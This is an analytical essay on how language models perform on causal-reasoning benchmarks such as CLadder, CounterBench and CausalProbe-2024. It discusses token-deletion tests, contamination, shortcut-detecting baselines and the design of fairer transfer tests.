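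Clarke and colleagues also deleted one token at a time from questions about marginal probabilities and ran GPT-5.2, from late 2025, 100 times on each version. The model answered one question correctly every time, but was almost always wrong when "hard" was removed from "hard-working". It answered a nearly identical question about other variables correctly 8% of the time, and deleting any one of several unimportant tokens raised this to almost 100%.

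No reliable calculation would behave like that. However, GPT-5.2 scored 74.9% on marginal questions when it answered directly and 99.1% with reasoning, and the deletions appear to have been tested only on direct answers. The deletion results show how fragile an answer can be when the model cannot work through the arithmetic first. Marginal questions also belong to the first rung of Pearl's ladder.

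### From CLadder to CounterBench

A model that has learned to reason about causes should also do well on a test someone else built, so Clarke and colleagues gave CounterBench's 1,200 counterfactual questions to OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. All scored close to chance, between 48.6% and 52.2%, while a random forest scored 79.1%.

The prompt asked for a one-word answer, so models without built-in reasoning had no room for written steps. This matters a great deal on CounterBench. Chen and colleagues, who built it, tried several prompts on models from 2024:

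| Model | Plain prompt | CausalCoT | CoIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 75.8% | 89.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.9% | 74.2% | 91.8% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.6% | 59.0% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.4% | 59.8% | 79.9% |

CoIn, their own prompt, includes solved examples and has the model write each variable as a logical rule, apply the change, work forward to the outcome and then check the result. GPT-4o's 52.2% in Clarke and colleagues' test matches its score with the plain prompt, so that test measured only how well the model performs when it answers in one word.

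Two of the runs did allow reasoning, and their low scores are harder to explain. GPT-5.5 scored 50.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 52.1%, well below what GPT-4o, a much older model, achieved with CoIn. Yet GPT-5.5 had scored 94.0% on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals, which are very similar to the questions in these runs. CLadder-specific patterns seem an unlikely explanation for that 94.0%, because the forest couldn't find any.

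Unfamiliar conventions may be part of the explanation. In CounterBench, "X causes V1" means that V1 occurs exactly when X does, and "not Druk causes Plog" means that Plog occurs exactly when Druk doesn't. "We observed" can also refer to the imagined world. In a solved example from the CoIn prompt, pexu causes kraz, and pexu without kraz causes hwax. The question says somebody observed hwax and asks what would happen without kraz. Hwax could never occur in the actual world, because pexu always causes kraz.

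The two doctoral students who scored about 98% had practice examples, written guidelines and a discussion beforehand, while the one-word prompt apparently gave models none of these. Still, unfamiliar conventions shouldn't reduce a strong reasoning model to chance on every kind of question. A model that always gave the same answer would score exactly 50%, as GPT-4o mini did on four of the five question types in Chen and colleagues' test. Counting each model's yes and no answers would show whether the models did something similar here or the scoring failed.

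The forest's score of 79.1% is also puzzling. Clarke and colleagues describe it as transfer, but a forest trained on CLadder scored 48.6% on the CLadder questions that most resemble CounterBench. The forest that scored 79.1% probably learned from CounterBench's own questions. If so, its score is evidence of shortcuts in CounterBench rather than a transferable skill.

The fine-tuned models provide a clearer comparison. After fine-tuning on 4,000 CLadder examples, OLMo-3.1-32B's score on CounterBench rose from 50.4% to 71.5%, and Qwen2.5-3B's rose from 50.5% to 59.2%. So at least some of what they learned was useful outside CLadder, though it may have been how to read this style of question.

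### Whether the models have seen the test

CLadder has been public since December 2023, and copies have spread across many repositories, so newer models could easily have trained on it. Clarke and colleagues point out that scores rise with a model's release date, but newer models are also better at most other things. The rise also isn't uniform, since GPT-5.6 Luna scored 66.7% on their questions, while a GPT-4 version from June 2023, before CLadder came out, scored 71.0%.

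More direct evidence comes from CausalARC, a 2025 test that uses randomly sampled tasks to avoid memorisation. According to Clarke and colleagues, its developers noticed that OpenAI's o4-mini produced CLadder-style output unprompted, which suggests that it had seen CLadder or something derived from it. This doesn't show that o4-mini knew how to exploit the format, but it makes exposure a realistic concern for models of that period.

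Testers can instead use material that is newer than the model's training data. Chi and colleagues built a question set, CausalProbe-2024, from articles that the BBC and the Guardian published between January and April 2024, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write most of the questions and answers. The training data of all four models they tested ended before 2024.

| Model | COPA | e-CARE | CausalProbe, easy | CausalProbe, hard |
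|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 99.1% | 86.1% | 75.8% | 69.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94.8% | 81.4% | 73.2% | 67.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 93.7% | 77.8% | 71.5% | 65.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% | 68.4% | 61.6% | 56.5% |

The second row suggests a cause for the drop other than the new material. GPT-3.5 Turbo got more than a quarter of the easy questions wrong even though it had written both the questions and the official answers. Some of these official answers may be wrong or depend on details of the article that the question leaves out.

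Later results also suggest that unfamiliarity did not cause the low scores in 2024. In the CausalityCheck study, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored at most 70% on original questions from this data set, no better than Claude 3 Opus had. If unfamiliarity had been the cause, these newer and much stronger models should have done better, because by then the news was no longer recent and the data set was public.

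Chi and colleagues also tried to confirm that the text was new to the models, using a method from *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023). The method averages the log probabilities that a model gives to the least probable words in a passage. Text from the training data should contain fewer words that the model rates as very improbable, so its average should be closer to zero. The researchers report the average with its sign reversed and treat smaller values as evidence that the text is new, but smaller values actually suggest that the model has seen it. For Llama 3, with the least probable 20% of words, the value was 12.2 for COPA and 7.3 for the easy news questions.

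This doesn't mean that Llama 3 had seen the 2024 news. GPT-3.5's smooth prose is easy to predict, and each news question comes with a background passage, whereas COPA's sentences are very short. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) notes that the method's results depend on text length and are unstable for short texts. The publication dates are much better evidence that the material was new.

### Ways to detect or prevent shortcuts

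A model's written steps are an unreliable guide to how it reached an answer, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told the magazine that the steps don't necessarily reflect what happens inside the model. In a 2025 study that the essay describes, 30% to 60% of the steps written by open reasoning models had little effect on their answers to maths questions. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw steps, so outsiders can't easily check them. Apple separately found that reasoning models collapse on harder puzzles, though Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that models since GPT-5.5 no longer have this problem.

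Clarke and colleagues recommend always comparing language models with a simple model trained on the same public data. Such a baseline takes little compute, but it can find only the patterns its features can express. In *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on single words, word pairs and measures of readability from 19 benchmarks, including CLadder. On nine of them, the classifiers did detectably better than chance. Clarke and colleagues report that CLadder was one of the least vulnerable. Their own forest used which of two percentages was larger as a clue, and word counts don't reveal that.

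A simple model's success also doesn't prove that a language model uses the same clues. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that language models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and Writer tended to do better on questions the researchers' classifiers got right than on those the classifiers got wrong, but the effect was small, and the first set may simply have been easier. The comparison is still worth making for CLadder. If GPT-5.5 did about as well on the questions the forest got wrong as on those it got right, the forest's patterns couldn't explain GPT-5.5's score.

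Deletion tests need a baseline too, and a generator makes it possible to compute one. Let r be what remains of a question after the deletion. The ideal guesser's score is the average over all questions of

max(P(yes | r), P(no | r))

Testers can estimate these probabilities by having the program fill in the missing part many times and counting how often the answer is yes. A model that scores above this level must be using information that isn't in the remaining text or in the baseline's assumptions, such as memorised answers. A score at or below it is compatible with sensible guessing. Testers could also add a third option, "cannot be determined", which a model that reasons from the numbers should choose when they are missing.

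Clarke and colleagues also suggest keeping the generator and its output private, as the organisers of at least one causal inference competition have done, so that models can't train on the patterns in advance. But outsiders then can't inspect the test, and Clarke and colleagues were able to find CLadder's faults because its code was public. An independent group with access to the code could check it without releasing it. A company also receives any questions sent to its model, so a private test needs new templates from time to time as well as new numbers.

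Checking whether a high score carries over to an independently built test is the most convincing remedy in principle, but only if both tests require the same skill. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 41.3 points overall on the open-ended questions of *The Illusion of What If*. These questions require a model to think of the consequences itself, so it could do much worse on them than on CLadder even if it used no shortcut on CLadder. A model could also do well on a second test without causal reasoning. On the short counterfactual questions of *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), GPT-5 scored at least 90% when the context agreed with existing knowledge, but knowledge alone may be enough to answer those questions.

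A better transfer test would use CLadder's query types and graphs, with wording and numbers from a separate team. The prompt should explain every convention and include a few solved examples, and people should take the test under the same conditions. The test should also contain many confounded questions in which the observed difference has the opposite sign from the causal effect, so that simply comparing two percentages gives the wrong answer.
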